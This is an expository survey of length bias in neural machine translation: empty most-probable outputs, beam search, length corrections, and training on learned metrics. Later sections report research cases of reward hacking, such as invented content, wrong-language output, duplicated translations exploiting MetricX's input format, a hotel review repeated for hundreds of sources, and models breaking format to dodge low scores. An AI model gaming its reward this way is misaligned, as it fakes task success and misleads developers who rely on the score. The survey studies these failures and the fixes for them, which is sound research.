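A neural translator usually searches for the output to which its own model assigns the highest probability. Each added word lowers an output's probability, so the most probable output is often much too short, and for many sentences it is empty. In practice, translators mostly avoid this problem because their search is too weak to find such outputs. The proxy objective here is the model's own probability, rather than a metric such as BLEU as in the earlier cases.

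### How probability ranks translations

The model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, based on the source sentence and the tokens already written. One of these tokens is an end marker, which finishes the translation. The probability of a whole output y with m tokens, for a source sentence x, is the product

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · P(end | x, y₁, …, yₘ)

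Systems add the logarithms of these factors instead of multiplying the factors themselves. Each further token lowers the total, as it does in the language model of a phrase-based system.

*Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs* (Shi, Xiao and Knight, 2020) reports that a German–English model gave the tokens of the human translation an average log-probability of −0.51, which is a probability of about 60%. At that average, a correct 20-token translation scores about −10.2, or one chance in 27,000. The empty output scored higher, at −9.41, even though the model gave an immediate stop only one chance in 12,000.

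A translation cut off halfway can outscore the full one in the same way. The last ten tokens lower the log-probability by about 5.1, so stopping after the first ten scores higher if the end marker has a probability above 0.6% at that point.

Phrase-based systems had some protection against short output because they could stop only after translating every phrase of the source, though they still needed the word penalty to keep their output long enough. A neural translator can stop without covering the whole source.

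### What a narrow beam hides

No system can score every possible output, so most neural translators have used beam search. At each step, it extends the k best partial translations with every token in the vocabulary and keeps the k best results, where k is the beam size. Finished translations stay in the list without growing, and the search ends when the best translation in the list is finished. With a beam size of 1, known as greedy search, the system takes the most probable token at each step.

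A narrow beam discards the empty output before the scores of longer outputs fall below it. Murray and Chiang (2018), in *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation*, show this for the sentence "The British women won Olympic gold in pairs rowing". The end marker ranked 622nd among the possible first tokens, so any beam smaller than that dropped the empty output at the first step. By the third step, the correct translation already scored lower than the empty one would have.

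Koehn and Knowles (2017) brought the problem to wide attention in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*. They varied the beam size for eight language pairs, and in almost all cases BLEU rose as the beam widened, then fell. The best beam size ranged from 4 for Czech–English to about 30 for English–Romanian. BLEU fell mainly because wider beams produced shorter translations. In phrase-based systems, a wider beam had typically improved results, if only slightly.

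### What exact search finds

Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, built a search that always finds the most probable output. A translation's score only falls as it grows, so the search can abandon any partial translation that scores below the best complete one found so far. They ran the method on 2,169 English–German news sentences.

| Search | BLEU | Length ratio | Most probable output missed | Empty outputs |
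|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 1.02 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam of 10 | 30.3 | 1.00 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0.06 | 0% | 51.8% |

The most probable output of a larger and better model was still empty for 25.8% of sentences. For the model in the table, it was empty for almost every sentence longer than 40 tokens.

Exact search produces useless translations even though it fully optimises its proxy, the model's probability, whereas PRO produced monsters because it failed to optimise its own.

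Banning the empty output doesn't solve the problem. When Stahlberg and Byrne required outputs to have at least a quarter as many tokens as the source, many were still only 0.3 to 0.5 times the source length. But when they fixed the length to that of the reference, exact search scored 37.9 BLEU on the sentences it could finish, compared with 37.0 for a beam of 10. Probability is evidently a decent guide for choosing among translations of equal length, but not for choosing between a long translation and a short one.

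### Why does stopping early score so well?

The search selects the empty output over a full translation when stopping immediately has the higher log-probability. This could happen because good translations score too low or because stopping scores too high.

Each good translation gets a low probability partly because there are so many of them. If a sentence has ten places where two wordings are equally good, it has 1,024 good translations, each with a probability of at most about one in a thousand. With twenty such places, there are about a million. An empty output with a probability of one in 100,000 would score below the good translations in the first case but above them in the second, even if the model is right about every wording. *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding* (2022) supports this account by comparing two tasks that used the same type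 of network. Wide beams hurt translation but not grammar correction, which usually has few right answers.

Label smoothing, a common training method, lowers the score of good translations further. It sets the target probability of the correct token to about 0.9 instead of 1 and spreads the remaining 0.1 over the vocabulary. Liang, Wang and Cao (2022), in *The Implicit Length Bias of Label Smoothing on Beam Search Decoding*, show that this acts as a constant penalty of log 0.9, or about −0.105, on every token. It also keeps the end marker's probability from falling below 0.1/32,000 in a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. If such a model fitted its training target perfectly, no translation longer than about 120 tokens could score higher than the empty one.

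Removing label smoothing has a smaller measured effect than that limit might suggest. Shi and colleagues trained models with and without it and translated 200 sentences per direction with a beam of 512. Removing it reduced the share of empty German–English outputs from 52.5% to 43.0%. Without smoothing, their 20-token example scores −8.0 and beats the empty output, which scores −8.94, but a 23-token translation would still lose to the empty output. In the English–German tests by Liang and colleagues, widening the beam from 4 to 200 lowered BLEU by 2.8 points with label smoothing and 2.1 without.

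Shi and colleagues found a much larger effect when they changed the marker that ends each sentence. Every training sentence ends with the same marker, whatever its length, so the network has to make this marker very probable at many different positions. This seems to leave the marker with too much probability at the first position, where it produces an empty output. They replaced it with 512 markers, one for each sentence length. The share of German–English outputs that were empty fell from 52.5% to 2.5%, and the length ratio rose from 0.26 to 0.74. The shared marker thus accounts for most of the empty outputs, but the translations were still about a quarter too short.

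Noise in the training data may also be a cause. Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*, found that in 1.1% to 2.0% of the sentence pairs in two standard collections, the "translation" was largely a copy of the source. When they replaced 1% of the translations in clean data with such copies, the BLEU score fell by 3.3 points with a beam of 20. The first copied word is improbable, so a narrow beam drops it. A wider beam can keep it, and after about three copied words the model is nearly certain to go on copying.

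A copy is about as long as the source, so this result explains the drop in quality better than the drop in length. Ott and colleagues also ranked translations by their average score per token, which would have removed most of the very short outputs.

Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, extend the argument to any bad output that recurs in the same form. With 20 equally good translations and 10 equally common bad outputs, a bad one becomes the most probable only if more than a third of the data is bad. With 2¹⁰⁰ good outputs, which they suggest as a figure for the abstract of a scientific paper, one bad example in a trillion is more than enough. Even a perfectly trained model would then give a bad output the highest probability. This explains how an output with a tiny probability can still be the most probable one, but that probability need not come from noise in the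 training data. Shi and colleagues had removed every pair with an empty side from their English–German data, and about half their outputs were still empty.

Sountsov and Sarawagi (2016), in *Length bias in Encoder Decoder Models and a Case for Global Conditioning*, attribute the preference for short output to word-by-word training. Training compares the correct token only with other tokens at the same position, so only the first step compares a full translation with an immediate stop. Once the correct first word is comfortably more probable than the end marker, further training does little to widen the gap. But for the full translation to outscore an empty one, that gap must make up for the probability lost with each later word.

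They tested this on artificial data in which the best long sequence had a probability of 54%, whatever its length, and the one-token sequence had a probability of 40%. Without a penalty on large parameters, a word-by-word model learned to rank the long sequence first. With a moderate penalty, it failed to do so when the long sequence had more than two tokens. In this test, therefore, multiplying word probabilities caused the bias only when the model also fit its data imperfectly, as real models do.

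### Is the most probable output the right target?

Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, argue that searching for the single most probable output causes much of the problem. They drew random samples from translation models, choosing each token with the probability the model gave it. The samples were roughly as long as the human translations, while beam search usually gave shorter ones. When they drew 1,000 samples per sentence, the empty output appeared at least once for 3% to 33% of sentences, depending on the language pair and test data. For those sentences, it made up about one sample in a thousand.

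So a model's probabilities can reflect the right range of translation lengths even when its single most probable output is empty. But a typical sample from the model is a poor translation. For English–German news, single samples scored 20.5 on METEOR, compared with 34.9 for beam search.

Eikema and Aziz therefore proposed choosing among the samples by minimum Bayes risk decoding. The system draws 30 samples, scores each one using the others as references, and returns the one with the highest average score. An empty output scores poorly because it resembles none of the others. They used METEOR both to choose the outputs and to evaluate them, which gives the method an advantage over beam search. It averaged 26.0 on the test sets for Nepali and Sinhala, which have little training data, compared with 24.3 for beam search. On English–German it scored 31.5, below beam search's 34.9. The method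 avoids empty output by relying on a metric from outside the translation model, and later systems often use a learned metric.

### Correcting the score

Most developers kept beam search and changed the score. If s is the log-probability of an output and m its number of tokens, there are three common corrections:

Length normalisation: s / m

Google's version: s / [(5 + m)^α / (5 + 1)^α]

Word reward: s + γ · m

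In the earlier example, the correct translation has 21 tokens and the empty one has 1, counting the end marker. Length normalisation changes their scores to −0.49 and −9.41, so the correct translation scores much higher. Google's version with α at 0.2 gives −7.61 and −9.41. With a word reward, any γ above 0.04 puts the correct translation ahead of the empty one, though putting it ahead of translations that stop partway can require a larger γ.

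The word reward is the same feature as the word penalty in phrase-based systems. If the reward γ is 0.6 per token and nothing else changes, an extra token raises the score when its probability is above 55%.

Murray and Chiang tested two of the corrections on a Russian–English system.

| Correction | BLEU, beam 10 | Length ratio, beam 10 | BLEU, beam 1,000 | Length ratio, beam 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
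| None | 24.9 | 0.90 | 3.7 | 0.31 |
| Length normalisation | 26.2 | 0.96 | 25.3 | 1.02 |
| Word reward | 26.5 | 0.98 | 25.7 | 1.02 |

Either correction removes nearly all the damage from the wide beam, which is strong evidence that short output caused most of it. This doesn't show which of the explanations above is right, because a reward for length would help regardless of why the output was short. Stahlberg and Byrne are less satisfied with length normalisation. With it, exact search produced output of about the right length but scored 36.4 BLEU, below the 37.0 of an ordinary beam of 10.

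Developers commonly choose α or γ by looking for the best BLEU on held-out sentences. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) reports that in such a search for English–French, raising α from 0 to 0.8 lifted BLEU from 30.3 to 31.2. Combining a smaller α with a penalty for neglected source words lifted it to 31.4, and the team settled on 0.2 for both α and the penalty's weight. *Machine Translation between Vietnamese and English* (2018) recommends values of 2.0 to 3.0, also chosen by BLEU, for similar formulas. These values are at least ten times as high as Google's.

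Developers thus still use an outside metric to set the length, although probability had seemed to make one unnecessary, and their choice of metric matters. In Murray and Chiang's French–English test with a beam of 10, the word reward raised the length ratio from 0.94 to 1.03. BLEU fell from 30.0 to 29.4, while METEOR rose from 32.4 to 32.8. A developer would therefore have kept the longer output when tuning on METEOR but rejected it when tuning on BLEU.

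Murray and Chiang themselves set γ without either metric. Their rule raises γ when the output is shorter than the references and lowers it when the output is longer:

γ ← γ + η · (reference length − output length)

Here η is the step size. The method directly targets a length ratio of 1, so it reproduces the verbosity of the tuning references, much as MERT does. The best γ varied with the language pair and the beam size. With a beam of 10, it was 1.20 for French–English and 0.35 for English–French.

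### Do large language models still do this?

Large language models also write token by token and finish with an end marker, so the same arithmetic applies to them. Yoshida and colleagues ran exact search on LLaMA-7B, a small language model from 2023, using 1,000 general instructions. The most probable response was empty for 70.7% of them. For two versions trained further on instructions and full responses, the shares were 16% and 7.7%. These were not translation tasks, and the models are old. Language models usually produce text by sampling, which does not search for the most probable output, so it does little harm if that output is empty.

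Long documents could make output too short again for a different reason, because a neural model can fail at lengths it has rarely seen, however it searches. In one test by Variš and Bojar, a network trained to copy strings of 11 to 15 characters copied new strings of that length perfectly but copied none of 16 to 20 characters correctly.

Peng, Bawden and Yvon (2025), in *Investigating Length Issues in Document-level Machine Translation*, looked for a similar effect in translation. They gave two systems the same English TED talks in pieces of increasing size, from single sentences to whole talks. Quality fell as the pieces grew, mostly near the end of the translation, even at lengths the systems had seen in training. Training more evenly on early and late positions helped one system but made little difference to the other, which had the decoder-only design typical of large language models.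 The decline is not direct evidence of early stopping, because badly translated sentences would lower the scores in the same way as missing ones.

Newer models still leave words out in some conditions. *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (2026) tested models on translation between artificial languages. The main errors made by GPT-5, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced, included omitting words, choosing the wrong words and copying words from the source. Translating an invented language from its rules is very different from translating a French report, so the error rate there is weak evidence about ordinary use.

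In the 2026 comparison of literary translations, the machine versions were about as long in total as the human ones, but they could still have left out a paragraph if the rest was wordy. To find out whether current models skip parts of long documents, researchers would have to match each source sentence with its translation and count the sentences that have none.

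## What happens to length when translators are optimised on learned metrics?

A learned metric is a neural network trained on human ratings to score translations. Systems optimised on such metrics have sometimes produced translations that were too long, but the worst recorded failures were output in the wrong language and invented content. One system gave the same hotel review as its translation of hundreds of different sentences. On ordinary translations, learned metrics slightly favour shorter or longer wording, depending on the metric, but these biases poorly predict what optimisation will produce.

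### How a learned metric is trained

Training a learned metric starts with translations that people have rated. In the most detailed rating scheme, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), annotators mark every error and its severity. A minor error adds 1 point to the penalty and a major one adds 5, so a translation with one major and two minor errors has a penalty of 7.

To build a learned metric, developers usually take a network pretrained on text in many languages and train it to predict human ratings from the source, the system's translation and usually a reference. COMET and MetricX work this way, while BLEURT uses only the translation and the reference. Quality-estimation metrics such as CometKiwi need no reference, so they can score translations of text that nobody has translated before. AutoMQM, a newer method, prompts a language model to list the errors as a human annotator would,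 then adds up the penalties.

Because BLEU has a brevity penalty and METEOR has α, we could calculate in the earlier sections when an extra word raises the score. Learned metrics have no such term, so any effect of length comes from patterns in the rated translations used to train them, and researchers can find it only by experiment.

### Three ways to optimise on a metric

Reinforcement learning changes the translation system itself. The system samples several translations of a sentence, the metric scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more probable. The GRPO method compares each score with the average for all the sampled translations of that sentence. If four translations score −2, −3, −3 and −8, the average is −4, so the first three become more probable and the last becomes less probable.

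Reranking leaves the system as it is. The system produces a number of candidates, and the user gets the one with the highest score.

Minimum Bayes risk decoding, which Eikema and Aziz used in place of beam search, also leaves the system unchanged. Of the samples s₁ to sₙ, it picks the one that agrees best with the others:

y* = the sᵢ with the highest value of (1/n) · Σⱼ u(sᵢ, sⱼ)

Here u is the metric, which scores one sample using another as the reference. Müller and Sennrich (2021), in *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation*, tested how the choice of u affects length. They used word-matching and character-matching metrics, not learned ones, and drew 100 samples per sentence. The table gives length ratios calculated from their average lengths. The metric chrF compares short runs of characters; chrF-2 gives more weight to recall and chrF-0.5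 gives more to precision.

| Output | Danish–Esperanto | Azerbaijani–English | Belarusian–Russian | German–French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single random sample | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Chosen with BLEU | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Chosen with METEOR | 1.03 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.01 |
| Chosen with chrF-2 | 1.05 | 1.02 | 0.99 | 1.03 |
| Chosen with chrF-0.5 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.89 |

Müller and Sennrich conclude that the method inherits the length bias of its metric, and the order of the rows supports this. For Danish–Esperanto, moving the weight from precision to recall makes the output 18% longer, even though the samples come from the same system. But their statement that METEOR makes output too long holds for only two of the four language pairs.

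The excess is also much smaller than the 21% that He and Way measured when they tuned a Chinese–English system to METEOR. The experiments differ in many ways, but one likely reason is that decoding can only choose among samples of roughly normal length. Reranking has the same limit, but reinforcement learning does not, because each round of training changes the system that produces the next candidates.

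### Do learned metrics mark long passages down?

In *Penalizing Length*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested six quality-estimation metrics on professional translations from English into ten languages. Editors had revised the translations thoroughly, so the researchers treated them as free of errors. From each document they took the first five segments, each one or two sentences long, and built five passages: the first segment alone, the first two together, and so on up to all five. Each step adds only correct text, so the score should stay the same.

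Instead, it fell for every metric in every language. The table shows the size of the drop on a 100-point scale, with the smallest and largest among the ten languages.

| Metric | Drop from one segment to five |
|---|---|
| MetricX-24 | 4.0 to 8.0 |
| CometKiwi | 1.5 to 5.6 |
| AutoMQM, Llama-3.1-8B | 2.5 to 9.3 |
| AutoMQM, Qwen3-8B | 5.4 to 13.5 |
| AutoMQM, Gemini 2.0 with extra training | 1.7 to 5.3 |
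| AutoMQM, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.8 to 8.6 |

A minor error lowers the score by 4 points on this scale, so MetricX-24 scored the longer passages as if they had one or two additional minor errors. When the metric was also given a reference translation, scores still dropped, but by less. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a reference indicates roughly how long a good translation should be.

The result depends on how clean the translations are. If a strict annotator would find one minor error in every four segments, adding four segments should lower the score by 4 points, which is the smallest drop for MetricX-24. Zhang and colleagues reply that the drops are far larger than leftover imperfections could explain. That is convincing for a drop of 13.5 points, which would require more than three minor errors in four segments, but less convincing for a drop of 2.

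This bias also matters less for optimising a system than for filtering training data. All the candidates for a sentence translate the same source, so a system can't raise its score by translating a shorter document. GRPO subtracts the average score for each source, which cancels any penalty that all translations of a long passage share. Developers who use a metric to filter training data, however, could throw out good translations of long passages.

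### Which of two equally good translations scores higher?

The relevant comparison for optimisation is between a shorter and a longer translation of the same source. Zhang and colleagues took passages of 200 to 500 tokens and had a language model rephrase each translation five times. They used a reference-based version of MetricX to pick the best two, and kept the pair only if the scores were close but not almost identical. Two professional translators then compared the texts without being told which was meant to be shorter. The researchers kept the 1,759 of 1,851 pairs that both translators judged equal in quality.

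An unbiased metric would score the shorter translation higher half the time. The table shows how often each metric did so, with each tie counted as half.

| Metric | Shorter one preferred, from English | Shorter one preferred, into English |
|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24 | 56.4% | 51.9% |
| CometKiwi | 50.4% | 60.4% |
| xCOMET-XL | 52.4% | 53.5% |
| AutoMQM, Llama-3.1-8B | 50.5% | 51.4% |
| AutoMQM, Qwen3-8B | 49.9% | 48.9% |
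| AutoMQM, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.6% | 42.2% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that learned metrics tend to favour the shorter translation, while language models used as judges are either neutral or favour the longer one. With roughly 850 to 900 pairs in each direction, chance alone can move a percentage by about three points, so the clear cases are MetricX-24 from English, CometKiwi into English, and Gemini in both directions. The way the pairs were selected may also have hidden some of MetricX-24's bias, since a related version of MetricX had already given both texts in each pair similar scores.

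The preference for shorter text can grow with the difference in length. For Korean–English, CometKiwi scored the shorter text higher in 55% of pairs that differed by up to 20 tokens, and in 92% of the 25 pairs that differed by 20 to 40. But this was not a general pattern. Most pairs fell into the first group, where one text is at most about a tenth longer than the other, so the experiment provides little evidence of how these metrics score a translation with several invented sentences at the end, a gap it shares with the human rankings behind METEOR.

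### The cause in MetricX's training data

Zhang and colleagues traced the drop on long passages to the ratings MetricX is trained on. They joined neighbouring segments from WMT data into blocks of up to 500, 1,000 and 2,000 tokens. Longer blocks received perfect scores less often, both from human raters and from MetricX.

The ratings reflect a real pattern, because longer passages are more likely to contain an error. If 70% of segments are error-free and errors occur independently, only 17% of five-segment passages will be error-free. A network trained on such data can lower its average prediction error by treating length as a sign of mistakes, but it will then underrate long passages that have none.

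A larger network might learn to tell the two apart, so Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with pairs on three sizes of MetricX-24. For translations from English, the smallest model gave the shorter text the better score in 51.6% of pairs, the middle one in 53.8% and the largest in 54.7%. Increasing the model's size evidently does not remove the preference for shorter text.

They then trained a version of MetricX to predict error density, which is the penalty divided by the segment's length, and multiplied the prediction by the length to get an ordinary score. With this version, the scores of error-free passages fell less steeply beyond three segments, and agreement with human ratings stayed within 1.5 points of the original metric's. This supports their account of why long passages lose points. They did not repeat the comparison of paired translations with this version, so it is less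 certain why the metric scores one of two equally good translations higher.

Multiplying by the length again matters for optimisation because using density itself as a reward would encourage padding. Suppose a 20-word translation has one major error, which counts as 5 points. Its density is 5/20, or 0.25 per word, and adding 20 words of harmless filler would halve it.

### Reinforcement learning before learned metrics

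Developers first used reinforcement learning with formulas like BLEU. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* describes a second stage of training on a single-sentence score called GLEU. It counts matching sequences of one to four words, calculates precision and recall, and takes the lower of the two:

GLEU = matches / max(sequences in the hypothesis, sequences in the reference)

This leaves little room to exploit length. Once the output is longer than the reference, every extra word raises the denominator. Leaving words out loses matches, and the denominator never falls below the reference's total.

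The second stage raised BLEU for English–French, but human ratings barely changed. The team suggested that the sample of rated sentences was too small, that the gain in BLEU was too small for people to notice, or that BLEU did not match what the raters valued. Any of these explanations could be true, and none involves a change in length. Optimising the proxy objective did no visible harm here and brought no visible benefit.

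### When invented text raises the reward

*Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) contains the clearest example of a length exploit under a learned metric. The researchers trained two systems on quality-estimation scores with a simple form of reinforcement learning. In each round, each system produces eight translations of every source sentence and trains on the one with the highest score.

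The correct English translation of one Chinese heading, about the rule for drinking Red Label whisky, scored 2.84 on COMET-QE-DA, an early quality-estimation metric. A version that added five invented rules, such as never drinking alone, scored 5.60. A German translation scored 4.58, even though it was in the wrong language. The heading ends in a colon, so a list reads naturally after it, and the fluent text evidently raised the score more than the invention lowered it.

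Overlong and wrong-language output stayed rare for much of the training and then surged, because each round of training amplified the effect of the one before. As a rough illustration, suppose the system trains on the highest-scoring of eight samples for each sentence, and that 2% of samples are overlong and always score highest. The chance that at least one of the eight is overlong is 1 − 0.98⁸, or 15%. If the system learned to reproduce its training examples exactly, 15% of its samples would be overlong in the next round, and an overlong sample would be selected for 73% of sentences. One round later, this would happen for almost every sentence. Real training moves more slowly, but the growth has the same form. Reranking eight candidates from the original system, with no further training, would select overlong output for only 15% of sentences.

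In three of the four settings He and colleagues plot for this metric, the reward kept rising while BLEURT, which they used as an independent check, fell. Their fix disqualifies any translation that is in the wrong language or whose length relative to the source is outside an acceptable range. The largest effect was on a system for Ukrainian, Czech and English. Its BLEURT score was 59.4 before this training, 41.4 after training without the fix, and 65.9 after training with it.

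When He and colleagues inspected the output, they found that severe wrong-language errors, not length, caused most of that collapse. Their paper shows that padding can earn a high reward and that length errors spread in training, but it doesn't report average lengths, so we can't tell from it how much longer the translations became.

Later developers have taken similar precautions. *PEGRL* (2026) trains a system on a quality-estimation reward and subtracts a penalty for "unbounded or excessively long outputs". The penalty suggests that its designers considered the risk real, but it doesn't show how often such output occurs.

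### What MetricX rewarded in low-resource languages

Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Mending the Holes*, used MetricX-24 as a reward for translating into languages with little training data. They applied GRPO to several language models, using news text in 22 source languages without reference translations. They found several ways a poor translation could get a good score.

MetricX scores run from −25 to 0, where 0 is best. One sample source sentence was about making gymnastics safe for athletes. A Chinese translation that added a clause about athletes training without worrying about safety scored −2.05, roughly the penalty for two minor errors. A Korean translation scored −2.36, although the task was to translate into Chinese, and an English paraphrase that translated nothing scored −3.08.

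One exploit used the metric's input format. MetricX-24 works with or without a reference, and takes all the texts joined together as one input. A small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, learned to write every translation twice, so that MetricX treated the second copy as a reference that matched the first perfectly. Larger models did not do this. The output was twice as long, but the length was a side effect, since other kinds of padding would not have worked the same way.

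The table gives average lengths for a larger model, LLaMAX3-8B, under different rewards. The length ratios are calculated from the token counts.

| Version | Wrong language | Average tokens | Length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 7.67% | 83.02 | 1.34 |
| MetricX reward alone | 92.43% | 40.00 | 0.64 |
| MetricX and language check | 3.96% | 79.09 | 1.27 |
| MetricX, language check and word alignment | 4.44% | 65.24 | 1.05 |
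| Reference | 0.00% | 62.04 | 1.00 |

In the second row, the system exploited the metric by writing in the wrong language, which it did in more than nine in ten outputs. The same content takes very different numbers of tokens in different languages, so the average of 40 is not comparable with the reference and does not show a severe shortening.

The third row is the fairer test of length, and its output is 27% too long. Liu and colleagues say that this version tends to over-translate. But the model's output was already 34% too long before the training began, so the MetricX reward didn't create the excess. The reward may have reduced the excess slightly, but most of it remained. The average could also hide a mixture of longer and shorter translations.

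Other scores suggest that quality fell in some way. With MetricX and the language check, BLEU fell from 18.8 to 13.7 for translation into seven widely spoken or representative languages, while the learned metric xCOMET rose from 69.5 to 73.0. Since the average length barely changed, the drop in BLEU must come largely from the words themselves or from how length was distributed across sentences.

### The word-alignment reward

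To penalise both additions and omissions, Liu and colleagues added a score that pairs words in the source with words in the translation. A separate network represents each word in its context as a list of numbers, and two words form a pair if their representations are similar enough in both directions. If the source has m words, the translation n words, and there are A pairs, the score combines precision A/n and recall A/m:

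F1 = 2 · (A/n) · (A/m) / (A/n + A/m) = 2A / (m + n)

The total reward is the MetricX score plus 20 · F1, or −25 if the language is wrong.

Suppose the source and the translation have 20 words each, and 16 words in each are paired with a counterpart in the other. F1 is then 0.8, which contributes 16 points to the score. Adding ten words with no counterpart reduces F1 to 32/50, or 0.64, and lowers the score by 3.2 points, about as much as three minor errors. Leaving out five words that had a counterpart instead reduces F1 to 22/35 and lowers the score by 3.4 points, roughly the same as the ten additions.

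The formula is METEOR's Fmean with precision and recall weighted equally and the source in place of the reference. If each word can pair only once, an extra word raises F1 when its chance of being paired is above F1/2, or 40% in this example. This threshold is much higher than the 9% for METEOR's ranking version in the earlier example.

A model can exploit the new reward by leaving words untranslated, because a word copied from the source pairs perfectly with itself and raises F1. Liu and colleagues therefore detect passages in the wrong language and remove them before counting the pairs.

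The developers also had to choose a weight for the alignment score. As they raised the weight from 0 to 20, BLEU on held-out text rose from 12.9 to 19.7, while xCOMET fell slightly, from 73.6 to 72.5. At 25, both got worse. They chose 20 because they trusted BLEU, the older formula, more than learned metrics in languages with little data, and because training directly on a learned metric can inflate scores on such metrics.

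The final version also improved on the original model by other measures. Human judges preferred its translations in 42% of comparisons for Azerbaijani–Portuguese and 51% for English–Kannada, and rated the two models' translations equal in 34% and 39%. The judges did not compare it with the version trained without word alignment, so their ratings don't show how much of the gain came from the better length.

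### Lexical, semantic and mixed rewards

BLEU rewards particular words, while learned metrics can reward a correct meaning in different words. In *MT-R1-Zero*, Feng, Cao and colleagues (2025) compared the two as rewards by training language models with GRPO on BLEU, on the learned metric CometKiwi, or on the sum of both. These are the English–Chinese results for a 7-billion-parameter model.

| Reward | BLEU | CometKiwi | xCOMET |
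|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 31.14 | 63.38 | 69.83 |
| BLEU | 40.11 | 64.57 | 70.21 |
| CometKiwi | 23.07 | 72.07 | 79.37 |
| BLEU and CometKiwi | 40.97 | 69.43 | 76.36 |

Training on CometKiwi alone raised both learned metrics but lowered BLEU by eight points. Feng and colleagues attribute the drop to translations that keep the meaning but use different words from the reference. Shorter output could also lower BLEU through the brevity penalty, but it would explain the whole drop only if the translations were 23% shorter than the references. The paper doesn't report their length, so shorter output could still explain part of the drop.

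Feng and colleagues report the length of the model's whole responses, which fell early in training and then grew. This doesn't show how the length of the translations changed, because each response also includes the model's reasoning before it translates. When they trained a version without the reasoning, it scored about as well.

The mixed reward did slightly better on BLEU than training on BLEU alone, and kept most of the gain on the learned metrics. If the two rewards have different weaknesses, an exploit that raises one will often lower the other. *Translation with Thought* (2026) combines BLEU and COMET for this reason. When trained on a learned metric alone, its model drifted towards vague paraphrases and words copied from the source, neither of which requires a change in length, and BLEU fell quickly.

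Including BLEU in the mixture also pushes output back towards the reference length. These experiments can't separate that effect from the benefit of matching the reference's wording.

### Invented content at a normal length

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *RIVAL*, checked output length and found no problem, although their model for translating Chinese video subtitles into English was exploiting the reward. Their reward model had learned to tell strong translations by GPT-4o from weak ones by the smaller model they wanted to improve. It picked the stronger translation in 99.5% of pairs.

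During training with GRPO, the reward rose steadily, but the model began adding content that was not in the source. A length check would have missed this because the translations showed "no significant abnormalities" in length. With GPT-4o as the judge, the gap between the model's translations and the strong translations narrowed at first and then widened, even as the reward kept rising.

Li and colleagues attribute the failure to the reward model's training data, which contained only the weak translations that the translation system produced at the start, before its output changed. PRO's ranker had a similar problem in its first round, when it had seen no translations of unusual length. Li and colleagues' solution is to update the reward model on the system's latest output, train the system again, and repeat.

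The reward model also learned to predict BLEU, which served as a second reward. For English–Chinese news, three rounds with the preference reward alone raised CometKiwi from 65.4 to 71.9 but lowered BLEU from 31.5 to 30.1. With the predicted BLEU added, CometKiwi reached 72.6 and BLEU reached 39.4. For Chinese–English, both versions improved on both metrics, but the mixed reward again gave a much higher BLEU.

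A model can gain by failing to produce a valid answer. In *R1-T1*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) used COMET as a reward, with a separate reward for putting the translation in the right format. They warn that a model may learn to break the format when its translation would get a very low COMET score. They removed this incentive by counting negative scores as zero.

### One sentence for every source

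Training on BLEURT produced the most extreme exploit. *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) trained translation systems on several metrics with minimum risk training, which scores 12 candidate translations of each sentence and adjusts the system to raise its expected score.

For English–German, training on BLEURT raised that score by 15% while BLEU fell to zero. On a test set of 3,003 sentences, the system gave the same translation 689 times and an almost identical one 386 times. The repeated translation was a clumsy hotel review in German, praising the location and the helpful staff. It scored 0.83 on BLEURT against the reference "May the sunshine always be with you" and 0.90 against the reference "a".

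Yan and colleagues found many hotel reviews in the system's training data, which made such sentences easy for it to produce. They suspect that BLEURT was trained on similar data and so did not penalise them. The review has 29 words, which is not extreme for a sentence, and the exploit did not depend on making a good translation longer or shorter. Minimum Bayes risk decoding with BLEURT would offer little protection if the samples included such a sentence, because that sentence would score well against all the others.

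The same paper also reports a failure that does involve length. BARTScore, another neural metric, measures how probable one text is given another. Training on it for German–English produced output that repeated "Mallorca!" over and over. Using a version that measures only how probable the reference is given the hypothesis, which is a form of recall, Yan and colleagues found endings that a system could add to a correct translation without lowering its score. As with METEOR, a metric that mainly measures whether the reference's content is present does little to penalise text added after it.

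## Do language models trained on preferences show the same failure?

Training on human preferences has made language models too wordy, much as tuning to METEOR did to translation systems. In experiments from 2023, this training lengthened answers by between 25% and 130%, and on two of three datasets the extra length explained most of the gain in reward. Some newer reward models still score longer answers too high, while others score correct answers too low for being wordy.

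### From human choices to a reward

A reward model is a neural network that gives each answer a score, R. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same question, record which one people choose, and fit the network so that its scores make those choices as probable as possible under the formula

P(A chosen over B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

A lead of one point thus predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. The developers then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to maximise the average of

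R − λ · drift

Here drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and λ sets how strongly to penalise it. The reward is a proxy objective for what people would choose. The penalty keeps the model close to the kind of answers people compared.

### How much of the reward came from length?

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual method at the time, to train a small Llama model on three sets of preferences. WebGPT contains people's choices between answers to general questions, Stack contains preferences based on upvotes for answers to technical questions, and RLCD contains automatically generated preferences between replies in a conversation.

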